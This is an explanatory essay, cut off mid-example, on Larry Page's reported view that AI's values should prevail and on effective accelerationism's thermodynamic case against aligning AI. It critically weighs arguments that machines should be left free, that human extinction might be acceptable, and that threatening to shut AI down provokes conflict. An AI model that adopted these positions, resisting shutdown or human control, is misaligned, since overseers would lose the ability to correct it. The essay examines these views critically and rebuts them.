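# Larry Page, effective accelerationism and the view that AI's values should be free to prevail

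## What Larry Page is reported to believe

Technologists disagree over whether people should make very capable AI follow human wishes or let it follow its own values. The dispute is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. AI safety researchers generally think such a system needs alignment, which means making it pursue the goals and values people intend. A smaller group thinks digital minds should be free to follow their own values, and some of its members accept that humanity may not survive if they do.

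Larry Page is probably the most powerful person said to hold a view of this second kind. Page co-founded Google and was still its chief executive in the summer of 2015, when he argued about AI with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, at a party in California's Napa Valley. Page called Musk a speciesist, someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The word comes from the debate over how humans treat animals, and Page extended it to minds made of silicon. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a guest and later wrote about the evening. Nearly everything publicly known about Page's view comes from people who heard him argue with Musk, or from writers who later spoke to them.

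### The party in Napa Valley

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) dates the evening to 18 July 2015. Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, hosted. Tegmark and Page had dinner with their wives and discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, which Page considered a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk began a long debate about the future of AI and what people should do about it. The debate continued into the early hours and drew a growing crowd.

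According to Tegmark, Page saw digital life as a "natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos. He thought the outcome almost certain to be good if people left digital minds free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Page also thought that life ought to spread through the Galaxy and beyond, and that it would have to be digital to do so. Tegmark does not say why Page thought it would have to be digital, but presumably it is because biological bodies cope badly with long journeys between stars.

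Page's two main worries were about human conduct. He feared that "AI paranoia" would delay the digital utopia, and that the military would take over AI, which would violate Google's slogan, "Don't be evil". Musk kept pressing him for details, and in particular asked why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that he treated some life forms as inferior just because they were based on silicon rather than carbon.

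Apart from that one word, almost all of this is paraphrase, published two years after the event. The name "digital utopianism" for Page's view is also Tegmark's, and nothing suggests that Page has ever used it.

"Digital utopian" is one of the labels Tegmark uses to sort opinion on when, if ever, AI will match humans at every cognitive task and whether that will be good for humanity. Digital utopians expect human-level AI within perhaps twenty to a hundred years and regard a good outcome as virtually guaranteed. Besides Page, Tegmark counts among them the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* inspired many of the others, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards). Techno-skeptics are also unworried, but only because they think human-level AI is so hard to build that it will not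 arrive for a very long time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100% sure it would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime. The beneficial-AI movement, of which Tegmark's main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, thinks human-level AI is possible this century and that a good outcome is achievable but not assured, so safety research now improves the odds. Tegmark places himself in this movement. He also includes Luddites, who are convinced the outcome will be bad and oppose AI altogether.

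The map's second question is about the good *of humanity*, so calling Page a digital utopian on that map means that he expects AI to turn out well for human beings. The summary of his speech at the party is less specific. A "good" outcome there could also mean one that is good for the digital minds or for the universe at large, and Tegmark does not say which Page had in mind.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

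All the main accounts of the quarrel include the insult, though its spelling varies. They disagree on the date, on what Page said about consciousness, and most seriously on what he expected to happen to people.

Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an excerpt from his biography of Musk, places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in Napa Valley. Musk argued that without safeguards, AI systems might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk replied that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental nonsense and asked why consciousness replicated in a machine would not be just as valuable.

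The earlier date is hard to accept. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in their *New York Times* investigation *Ego, fear and money*, place the argument at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015, which fits Tegmark's date. Rivlin (2025), in his book *AI Valley*, also dates it to the summer of 2015, and Musk testified in court that the conversation took place in 2015, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Isaacson's order of events also looks doubtful elsewhere. He presents Musk's talk with President Obama in May 2015 as a consequence of a meeting of a safety council for DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, but Metz and colleagues date the meeting to 14 August 2015.

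The date matters because Isaacson writes that the quarrel was why Musk was dismayed to learn, at the end of 2013, that Google was about to buy DeepMind, and why he tried to stop the sale. If the quarrel took place in 2015, it cannot have been the reason. There may have been two quarrels. Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto, and in a December 2026 interview he said they had talked about AI dozens or even hundreds of times. A biographer who heard about these talks a decade later could easily have combined several evenings into one.

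The two fullest accounts seem to conflict on consciousness. Page told Tegmark over dinner that the question was a red herring. If so, the case for digital life does not depend on whether machines feel anything. In Isaacson's account, Page retorted that a machine is just as valuable if consciousness can be replicated in it, which makes its value conditional on consciousness. A universe full of unfeeling machines would satisfy the first view but not the second. Page may have meant only that it was beside the point whether machines would *necessarily* be conscious, in which case the accounts do not conflict, but the record is too thin to tell.

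Metz and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people, two of whom had been at the party. In their account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with artificially intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk said that in that case humanity was doomed, and Page insisted that the utopia was worth pursuing. Neither the merger nor the competition appears in Tegmark's chapter. The merger would give people, or something descended from them, a place in the digital future, but the competition is less comforting because it doesn't ensure that ordinary humans would be among the winners.

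Musk gave the harshest version on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI laboratory he co-founded as a non-profit in 2015 and left in 2018. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes him as testifying that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk said he called this insane and Page then insulted him.

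### Optimism or indifference

Expecting a good outcome from AI is different from accepting human extinction, and a person can do either without the other. Someone who forecasts a good outcome may love humanity as much as anyone and see no need for safeguards. Accepting extinction is a value judgement, which matters only if that forecast fails. To find out whether someone holds it, one has to ask them whether it would be bad if the machines did kill everyone.

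Musk testified that he asked Page exactly that question and got a plain answer. In Tegmark's account, Musk asked a similar question, why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Answering that would mean defending a forecast, which is the kind of position Tegmark ascribes to Page. Musk's testimony also attributes a hopeful forecast to Page, since Roytburg reports that Musk told the jury Page predicted AI would bring utopia.

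Isaacson's version lies somewhere between the two. Page shrugs when Musk warns that humans could become irrelevant or extinct, but the words Isaacson gives him are about machines *surpassing* humans, which could happen without humans dying out. The phrase "just as valuable" doesn't settle whether Page would accept extinction either, because anyone who thinks two people equally valuable will still object if one kills the other.

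Only one account describes Page as indifferent to whether humanity survives, and it comes from Musk, his opponent in the argument. The accounts could be reconciled if Page spoke calmly of a slow succession, in which people merge with machines or give way to them over generations, and Musk thought he was talking about slaughter. This is a guess, but it would fit the other versions, which mention a merger and the "next stage of evolution".

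Musk has not always told the story in the same way. He told it again on a *Tablet* magazine podcast on 1 December 2026, which the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published in translation as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In this version, he recalls telling Page that the future must include humans, not only machine consciousness. Page calls him a speciesist for favouring humans, and Musk asks which team Page is on. The remark that extinction would be fine is missing, and Musk says only that Page *seemed* not to care whether humanity survived. The published text is an edited selection, so the omission proves little by itself. But "seemed" suggests that Musk was reporting an impression, and he would hardly have needed the word if he had heard Page say outright that extinction was fine.

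### How far to trust the witnesses

In the spring of 2014 Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute with his wife and three others, and its first big aim was to bring research on AI safety into the mainstream. In January 2015, six months before the party, Musk pledged to fund the institute's research programme, as Tegmark records. Tegmark therefore had reasons to present Musk as the voice of caution and Page as his opponent. Yet he writes warmly of Page, calling his defence passionate and eloquent and guessing that no human being may turn out to have had more influence on history. If Page had told a crowd of guests that human extinction was acceptable, Tegmark would have had every reason to report it in a book meant to alert readers to the stakes of AI. The omission counts against the harsher version, though it isn't proof, since Tegmark may have missed part of a long night or spared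 an acquaintance.

Musk had a more direct interest, because he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and its backer Microsoft, Roytburg reports, on the ground that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission. He traced that mission to his quarrel with Page. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", he testified, according to Dawn, and an open-source non-profit was to be the opposite of Google. An alarming account of Page's views therefore makes the purpose that the defendants allegedly abandoned clearer.

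Musk is also a competitor, as his own company, xAI, builds rival models. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued in court for keeping AI away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit business. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, questioned Musk's motive rather than the dangers of AI, suggesting that Musk's fears grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge. The judge also remarked that it was "ironic" for Musk to be creating a company in a field he thought so risky.

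Musk's words carry some more weight under oath than on a podcast, but only to a limited extent, because the court never had to decide what Page had said. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims as untimely, as Fortune (2026) reported. The jurors answered only questions about the time limit on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026), and Musk announced an appeal. In Musk's favour, the core of the story is older than the lawsuit, since Tegmark published the "specieist" charge seven years before Musk sued in 2024. The claim that Page called extinction "fine" has no such support in Tegmark, Isaacson or the *Times*.

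Musk's own views have moved closer to part of what he attributes to Page. On 3 August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a post that Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* takes as its starting point. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk added that, unfortunately, it looked increasingly likely that they were. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he used the image more optimistically, suggesting that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could count as success for humanity, though he remained concerned about safety.

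When the *Tablet* interviewer asked him in December whether the boot-loader role would be a tragedy or a law of nature, Musk answered that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. In Huxiu's translation, he said that humans should still remain as a backstop, because they have shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth, whereas nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. His preferred future is that of Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish. He also said the chance that superintelligence destroys all or nearly all of humanity was "not zero", according to another report of the same podcast, 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026).

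Page and Musk make more similar forecasts than the story of their quarrel suggests. Both expect digital minds to far surpass human ones and to carry intelligence into space, but they differ over whether humans must be there too. Musk's stated reason for wanting humans there is partly one of engineering, since they would be a backstop while the machines are unproven. That reason would no longer apply if the machines turned out to be reliable, but Musk would still have his declared loyalty to the human side, which Page called speciesism.

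### Page in his own words

No public statement by Page about superintelligence has turned up, nor has any reply to Tegmark, Isaacson, the *Times* or Musk. A news article on the first day of testimony, *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*, also notes that he had not commented. Nobody has therefore been able to check the paraphrases of his views against his own account, though his silence doesn't confirm them.

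Two older remarks are also relevant. In an October 2000 interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Page said that "artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google". He meant a search engine that would understand everything on the web, understand exactly what the user wanted, and give the right answer. This AI would serve human wishes, but Page was describing a product, long before anyone asked him about minds with wishes of their own. The second remark, which is more relevant, came at a TED event in 2014, where Page told Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. According to Fortune (2023), his reason was that Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal".

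Page publicly praised a plan whose whole purpose was to keep the human species from dying out, which is some evidence against the harsh reading. That evidence is limited, since he was being generous about a friend's company a year before the party, and a person can wish humanity well and still rank it below something greater. At the DeepMind meeting of August 2015, the month after the party, Page argued that AI would create more jobs than it took, according to the longer text of the *Times* investigation that ABS News Service reposted as *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023). This also counts against the harsh reading, because it is reassurance about the prospects of human workers. Page does not say in any of these remarks what he would think if the reassurance proved false.

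### The argument as premises

Put together from the several accounts, and in the form most favourable to Page, the argument runs as follows.

1. Digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Tegmark reports this, and Isaacson has Page calling the rise of machines beyond humans the next stage of evolution.
2. The step is desirable as well as natural. Tegmark reports this, and it is implied in Metz and colleagues, where Page insists on pursuing his utopia.
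3. Life should spread through the Galaxy and beyond, and it can do so only in digital form. The source is Tegmark alone.
4. A mind counts for no less because it is made of silicon, and to rank it lower on that ground is speciesism. All the accounts have the charge, Musk's testimony included. Only Isaacson ties the value of machines to their being conscious.
5. If people leave digital minds free, the outcome is almost certain to be good. This is Tegmark's report. Musk's testimony that Page predicted utopia supports the optimism but not the condition about freedom.
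6. The main dangers are delay caused by fear of AI and a military takeover of it. The source is again Tegmark alone.
7. If AI did wipe out humanity, that would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk alone attests this, under oath.

The first six premises are enough for the conclusion that people should build digital minds and let them be free. The seventh matters only if the fifth is false, in which case it is a reason not to mind. Whether the fourth is a fair charge is a question for moral philosophy. The fifth matters most in practice, because it makes safeguards look needless, but Page's reasons for it are also the least documented. Tegmark reports that Musk asked that night why Page was so confident, but reports no answer. A few years later the effective accelerationists, an online movement for the fastest possible technological progress, looked for an answer in thermodynamics.

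## The effective accelerationist case for following the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is far better documented than Page's view, because its best-known founder, Guillaume Verdon, wrote the argument down and has defended it in long interviews. Verdon is a physicist from Montreal who studied black holes, earned a doctorate in quantum machine learning and worked on quantum computing at Google. He left to found Extropic, which is developing a new kind of AI chip based on thermodynamics. He posted on Twitter as Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder.

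According to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, the movement began on 31 May 2022, when a user called swarthy published a newsletter defining it. Swarthy, Verdon and a third user took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that Verdon has admitted his own announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and includes many people worried about AI. It also borrows from accelerationism, an older school of thought that goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land.

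Verdon started the anonymous Beff Jezos account during pandemic isolation. In 2026 he said on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Stephen Hsu, that he had felt watched at Google and wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his status. Forbes identified him in December 2023. Verdon confirmed that month in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* that its reporters had compared his voice in recorded talks with Beff Jezos's in live audio chats. He said he admitted to running the account because "they had me cornered".

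### From free energy to capitalism

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) sets out the movement's physics in a list of short points. Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, published it on 10 July 2022, about six weeks after the launch.

Effective accelerationists start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into forms that absorb and dissipate energy well. A living thing is one such form, which takes in free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, and uses it to maintain and copy itself. Physicists write free energy as F = U − TS, where U is internal energy, T is temperature and S is entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. As an organism uses up free energy, it releases entropy into its surroundings, mostly as heat.

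From this, Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. The word "exponentially" comes from theorems by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, which relate the odds of a process running forwards rather than backwards to the exponential of the entropy it produces. The theorems may not support so broad a claim, but the rest of the argument depends on it.

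Replication then looks like a way of burning free energy faster, since two organisms use more than one, and evolution and intelligence become special cases of the same bias. Natural selection adapts a species over many generations, whereas an intelligent animal can notice within its own lifetime where food tends to appear and go there. On this account, consciousness is a threshold that intelligence crosses once it is large and layered enough.

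Jezos and bayeslord extend the argument from organisms to states and companies. They call these groups of agents "meta-organisms" and say they compete for resources as animals do. Under capitalism, they write, resources usually flow to the meta-organisms most useful to civilisation as a whole. They therefore regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it finds energy and utility in the environment and directs them towards civilisation's upkeep and growth. They credit Land with stressing the same idea.

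Jezos and bayeslord go beyond describing this process and recommend that people acknowledge it and help to speed it up, which they call following the "will of the universe". They put the phrase in quotation marks and explain it as leaning into a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations, so their argument doesn't require the universe to literally want anything. The argument still needs a reason for people to join in, and the 2022 text offers little beyond "faith" in the process and the promise of greater things to come.

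Verdon has since given several reasons. He told Fridman that the process is good because it produced us, and that life is a rare state of matter that survives only by growing. He also said we have a responsibility to the many future humans a larger civilisation could support. He put the case more bluntly to Hsu as "accelerate or die", meaning that whoever slows down will lose out to whoever doesn't.

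Another of Verdon's reasons is that he thinks energy is a better measure of progress than pleasure. He describes effective altruists as trying to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. In his view, pleasure is only a noisy signal that an organism is likely to survive, and anyone who maximises the signal ends up with drugs, slot machines and endless scrolling. He considers energy objective and hard to fake, so he prefers to measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much as the Earth receives from the Sun, a Type II uses the Sun's whole output, and a Type III uses a galaxy's.

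These reasons do not all support the same outcome, because a civilisation can climb the Kardashev scale without any humans in it, but a duty to future humans applies only if there will be some.

### The argument against central control

Jezos and bayeslord also argue against central control of technology. This argument resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, and someone could accept it while rejecting their claims about entropy.

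They write that regulators work with crude models that capture only the first- or second-order effects of their actions, while society is a chaotic system in which small errors grow quickly and no one can observe everything. They don't think total surveillance would help, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to models simple enough for people to understand and put into words. They add that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that anyone who corrupts the few people at the top gains control of everything below them.

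Their other objection is that planners suppress variety. They cite a theorem of the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. If all the members are equally fit, selection cannot raise the average. They argue that a government therefore slows adaptation when it makes firms, technologies or customs more alike so that they are easier to manage, and that over a long enough period a static society falls behind an adaptive one. They apply this argument directly to AI, and would let people discover its uses through the market.

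Verdon supported this with an engineering argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that if 10,000 employees all reported to one chief executive, even an AI in that job would struggle to absorb all their reports. He compared this to error correction in quantum computers, where the best schemes have layers and each part corrects the faults near it, while a scheme with one central node fails if that node fails. The argument applies equally to a single all-powerful AI and to a government, and Verdon uses it against both.

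### What it says of humans

Neither argument gives humans a special place. According to Jezos and bayeslord, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They contrast this with transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology, and describe part of the movement, including Jezos, as "post-humanists". Their reason is that intelligence has to leave the Earth to keep growing, because most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and they think it will need non-biological bodies to reach the stars. Tegmark attributes a similar reason to Page.

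They call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat improving humans as the only moral way forward. They predict that people will one day see that view much as they now see geocentrism, the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They also point out that humans would never have existed if every species in our ancestry had feared evolutionary forks.

One worry is that the successors might be "zombies", minds that act intelligently but feel nothing. They could capture any amount of energy without anyone enjoying it. Jezos and bayeslord reply that zombies would lose out in evolutionary competition with conscious minds. This relies on their earlier claim, for which they give no evidence, that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a certain scale. If the claim is false, the process they want to speed up could continue with no conscious beings left.

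The text allows several readings, with very different consequences for people. It could mean that AI should replace humans. Jezos and bayeslord never say so, though their remark about evolutionary forks comes close, since the ancestral species it refers to have nearly all disappeared. The text could also mean that humans should merge with machines. Jezos and bayeslord write that consciousness will have to be "transduced" to non-biological substrates, which might mean moving human minds into computers or building new minds.

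On another reading, e/acc is only the claim that nobody should steer the process, whatever the outcome. This reading fits the text best, because most of the text's practical advice is about leaving markets and experiments free. On this reading, e/acc doesn't call for human extinction, but it also provides no reason to prevent extinction if free competition led to it.

### What Verdon has said since

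In 2023, Fridman asked Verdon whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. In line with the merging view, Verdon thought it most likely that people would augment themselves with AI, as they already do with phones, and would coexist with AI that has no tie to biology. Fridman then raised the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that humans are currently doing the selecting, because they only run AI systems that are useful to them, and he compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs.

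He added that it was "not clear" to him that pure AI would outcompete humans working with AI, which leaves open the possibility that it would. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that the world will converge on whatever configuration of matter or information grows the most. If that is right, humans will remain part of the system only as long as including them makes it grow faster.

Verdon declined to give a probability that AI will kill all or most humans. He said that the range of possible futures is too large and chaotic for anyone to calculate the odds, and that evolution has biased people towards imagining the frightening ones. Yet in the same interview he said the laws of physics show that the future will be "better and grander statistically". He told Fridman that this was only a statistical statement, so he might defend it as a claim about averages. But a civilisation can grow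 on average while particular species within it die out, so the claim offers little reassurance about humans.

He has other reasons for worrying less. He doubts that AI will suddenly leap ahead once it reaches human level, because learning to control matter takes many costly experiments or simulations. He also believes in what accelerationists call hyperstition, the idea that believing in a future makes it more likely. He told Hsu that today's AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival. He thinks that if that changes, people who threaten to unplug them or bomb data centres could provoke the conflict they fear.

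Verdon worries most about concentrated power. He told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks was AI in the hands of a very few, especially a combination of governments and the companies that control the flow of information. He wants to keep capabilities roughly equal, above all through open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify. In 2024 Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* presented this as a possible "Second Amendment for AI", after the American right to bear arms. In 2026 Verdon explained the idea to Hsu's co-interviewer as a right to own computing power, along with extending free speech to machines, so that no central body could dictate what people think.

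Verdon's fear of concentrated power also explains why he rejects a global pause. A pause would have to cover every country and, as he put it, "every ounce of compute", since a single group that kept building would gain the advantage. He and Hsu conclude that only something like a world government could enforce it, and he is sure that such a body would attract people who want power for themselves. Many AI safety advocates fear concentrated power too, so this is probably his strongest point against them.

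It is less clear that spreading AI widely would keep people safe from the AI itself. Fridman asked whether a very capable AI might become the dictator Verdon was warning about. Verdon answered that centralised control has never been the best arrangement, and described how companies and markets work. Fridman replied that these were mostly human systems and that he hoped AI would not fail in some way of its own. Verdon pointed to the number of rival AI companies, which shows that no one company had taken over by 2023, but not that AI systems would keep one another in check once they were far more capable than people.

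Verdon gave his fullest answer on the fate of humans in the 2026 interview. Hsu raised the objection of someone who is attached to the human body and feels that nothing could make up for the disappearance of humans. Verdon said he understood the attachment, since evolution selects for it, but that people should step back and look at the whole. He said that humans who stay as they are will gradually become less fit and die out. They could instead change their genes quickly, perhaps with AI's help, or merge with machines. There will also be "pure synthetics", machines with no anchor in humanity. He expects all these paths to be taken and said he was "at peace" with that.

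The post-human strand has softened in tone more than in principle. Verdon now says he wants a "symbiotic outcome", talks about longer lives and better health, and insists that people need not leave their brains behind. Yet he still compares human-centred ethics with putting the Earth at the centre of the universe. He also told Hsu that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics, and that he wants to align humans with the persistence of machines as well as machines with human will. He says some of the early harshness and religious language, such as the "thermodynamic god" in a post that Reason quotes, was a performance, because he deliberately placed Beff Jezos at the opposite extreme from the prevailing view. But he still held the principle in 2026, when he was speaking under his own name.

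Verdon has moved further on central control. He told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. He said the top should exert little control because so little information reaches it, and gave the example of the US central bank setting a single interest rate. He can imagine some regulation of AI on that model, though he opposes all current proposals and thinks no regulation is best for now. E/acc's founders have not rejected technical safety work either. Bayeslord, quoted in The New Atlantis, called "reliability engineering" valuable, and Verdon expects customers to demand it if companies are liable for what their AI does.

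### How much of this the backers accept

Verdon describes e/acc as a thin framework that people can adapt, and many of its supporters seem to have adopted its policies without its physics. The most prominent is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who put "e/acc" in his online profile, as Dirt reported, and once called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason.

Andreessen published the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Its "techno-capital machine" resembles capitalism as the 2022 *Notes* describes it, an engine that keeps improving itself. But in the passage that Gizmodo quotes, he argues from trade, falling prices and endless human wants, and doesn't mention entropy. He also envisions 50 billion people settling other planets, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023). On this evidence, he shares the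 *Notes*' view of markets and its hostility to restraint, but there is no sign that he thinks people should base their decisions on thermodynamics.

Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was more explicit in a post quoted in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). He wrote that technological optimism is at the core of e/acc and that its supporters want "as much human abundance as possible". One of the movement's own posts, which Fridman read aloud, also lists human flourishing and a growing population among e/acc's goals, along with more energy, human-level AI and interstellar travel.

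The two versions would have different implications if AI ever stopped serving people. Someone who wants acceleration for the sake of human abundance would have a reason to slow down, but Verdon's measures of progress (the energy a civilisation captures and the intelligence it gets from each watt) could keep rising.

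## Whether physics and evolution give a reason to let AI run free

The thermodynamic argument for effective accelerationism starts from a sound result in physics, adds a claim about evolution and ends with advice about what people should do. Each step after the physics needs further support.

### The Crooks relation

When Jezos and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" some futures, they rely largely on a relation that the chemist Gavin Crooks published in 1999, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. In its simplest form, it is

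P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(S/k)

Here S is the entropy that a process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant, the natural unit of entropy. The process is e^(S/k) times as likely as its exact reversal. If S is 20k, the ratio is e^20, or about 485 million to one. By everyday standards, 20k is a tiny amount of entropy. A cell dissipates about that much when it breaks down a single molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel, according to *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024).

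Crooks's own example is a gas in a cylinder. Someone pushes a piston in at a steady speed, and in the reverse process pulls it out at the same speed. Over many repetitions, one can compare how often compression produces a given amount of entropy with how often expansion uses up the same amount.

The comparison is always between a process and the same process run backwards. Effective accelerationists need to compare two different futures that start from the same present, such as one in which AI takes over and one in which people stay in control. Dividing one Crooks ratio by another shows what is missing. If a system in state A could move to either B or C, then

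P(A→B) / P(A→C) = [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] × e^((S_B − S_C)/k)

where S_B and S_C are the amounts of entropy produced on the way to B and to C. Suppose that going to B produces 20k more. The exponential then favours B by 485 million to one. But the part in square brackets depends on the return journeys, and if B is 485 million times less likely than C to go back to A, the two factors cancel and the system is equally likely to end up in either state. Knowing how much entropy each future produces is therefore not enough to tell which is more likely. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, makes the same point: a path can be favoured over its own reversal without being favoured over completely different paths from the same starting point.

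### What Jeremy England found

England, the physicist who proposed dissipative adaptation, first worked on a narrower question, which was how much entropy something must produce in order to copy itself. His lower bound, published in 2013, is

S/k ≥ ln(g/δ)

where g is the rate at which each copy makes new copies, and δ is the rate at which each copy falls back into the ingredients it was made from. Replicators that grow faster or last longer must produce more entropy. In an earlier version of the paper, England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat. He also considered an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour. The minimum for that was 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA is so much more durable that its minimum would be 16, which is more than the reaction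 can supply, so DNA couldn't copy itself in this way at that speed.

Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived the relation behind this bound and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. He mentions as one consequence that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. Effective accelerationists can fairly cite this, but the bound only sets the minimum heat a replicator must dissipate to grow at a given rate, and dissipating more doesn't guarantee any growth. England was impressed by how little heat the bacterium wasted.

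Kolchinsky argues that the bound is also much weaker than it looks. He shows that a replicator can't both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at fixed rates per copy without violating the laws of thermodynamics. Most real replicators break down into other waste products instead, and no universal law then links their growth to their decay. At *E. coli*'s actual death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the minimum entropy the bound requires for copying a bacterium is 7.6k, less than half of what one ATP molecule accounts for. England estimates that the bacterium actually produces about 330 billion k.

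Dissipative adaptation, which England set out in 2015, comes closer to supporting e/acc because it concerns which structures are likely to form. He explained it to the physicist Sean Carroll in a 2020 podcast, *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, by comparing a collection of matter to a ball in a mountain range. Without an outside source of energy, the ball rolls downhill and random kicks sometimes knock it back up. An outside source works like ski lifts that run only from certain places. If a lift carries the ball over a high mountain with no lift on the far side, the ball can't return the way it came. Over time, the structure of the matter comes to reflect the times when it absorbed energy well.

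Some simulations support the idea. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) describes one by England and Jordan Horowitz, in which 25 chemicals reacted while outside energy boosted some of the reactions. The mixture often settled into ordinary equilibrium, but it reached rare states of extreme activity four times more often than expected. In those cases, the outside energy was driving it harder than in 99% of possible outcomes. In another simulation, particles formed and broke bonds until they resonated better with the frequency of the force shaking them. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found the same tendency in a small quantum model, where the best-adapted state was the one that had absorbed the most work and then dissipated the most heat.

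E/acc's reading of this work also appears in the scientific literature. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review, concludes that systems can adapt to dissipate the free energy available to them because dissipative paths are more likely.

Other results show the opposite. Marsh cites a chemical system, simulated by England and two colleagues, that ended up in states less able to absorb work than earlier ones. England told Carroll about other systems that absorb a lot of energy at first, then rearrange themselves and settle into a state where they absorb little. When Carroll asked what rule requires matter to absorb energy as fast as possible, England answered that "there is no such rule", because the result depends on the system.

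England's group had already explained why in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014). They found that the odds of an outcome depend on how many microscopic arrangements it covers, how easily the system can reach it, how much heat the system dissipates on the way, and how much that heat varies. They do not predict that a path will be likely just because it maximises average dissipation, since large fluctuations can cancel the advantage.

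England also told Quanta Magazine in 2017 that he wasn't claiming the theory showed much, in the short term, about what happens in biological systems or where life came from. Eugene Shakhnovich, a Harvard chemist who had supervised him as an undergraduate, was harsher and called any such claims "pure and shameless speculations". Jezos and bayeslord extend the theory much further, to companies, capitalism and superintelligence.

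An effective accelerationist could give up the theorems and argue from history. Whatever the mechanism, life on Earth has used new sources of energy at each stage, from bacteria to humans with power stations. I think that is the best reply available on the physics, but the evidence comes from a single planet, and it doesn't help to choose between the futures people are arguing about. A civilisation in which humans direct superintelligent machines could capture as much sunlight as one in which the machines have replaced them. Even a real bias towards using more energy would therefore be no reason to give up on alignment.

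### Fitness and worth

Jezos and bayeslord's claim about evolution relies on Fisher's theorem, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1.0, meaning that each member leaves one descendant on average, and the other half has a fitness of 1.2, so the mean is 1.1. One generation later, the fitter type makes up about 54.5% of the population and the mean has risen to about 1.109. The gain of about 0.009 equals the variance in fitness (0.01) divided by the original mean.

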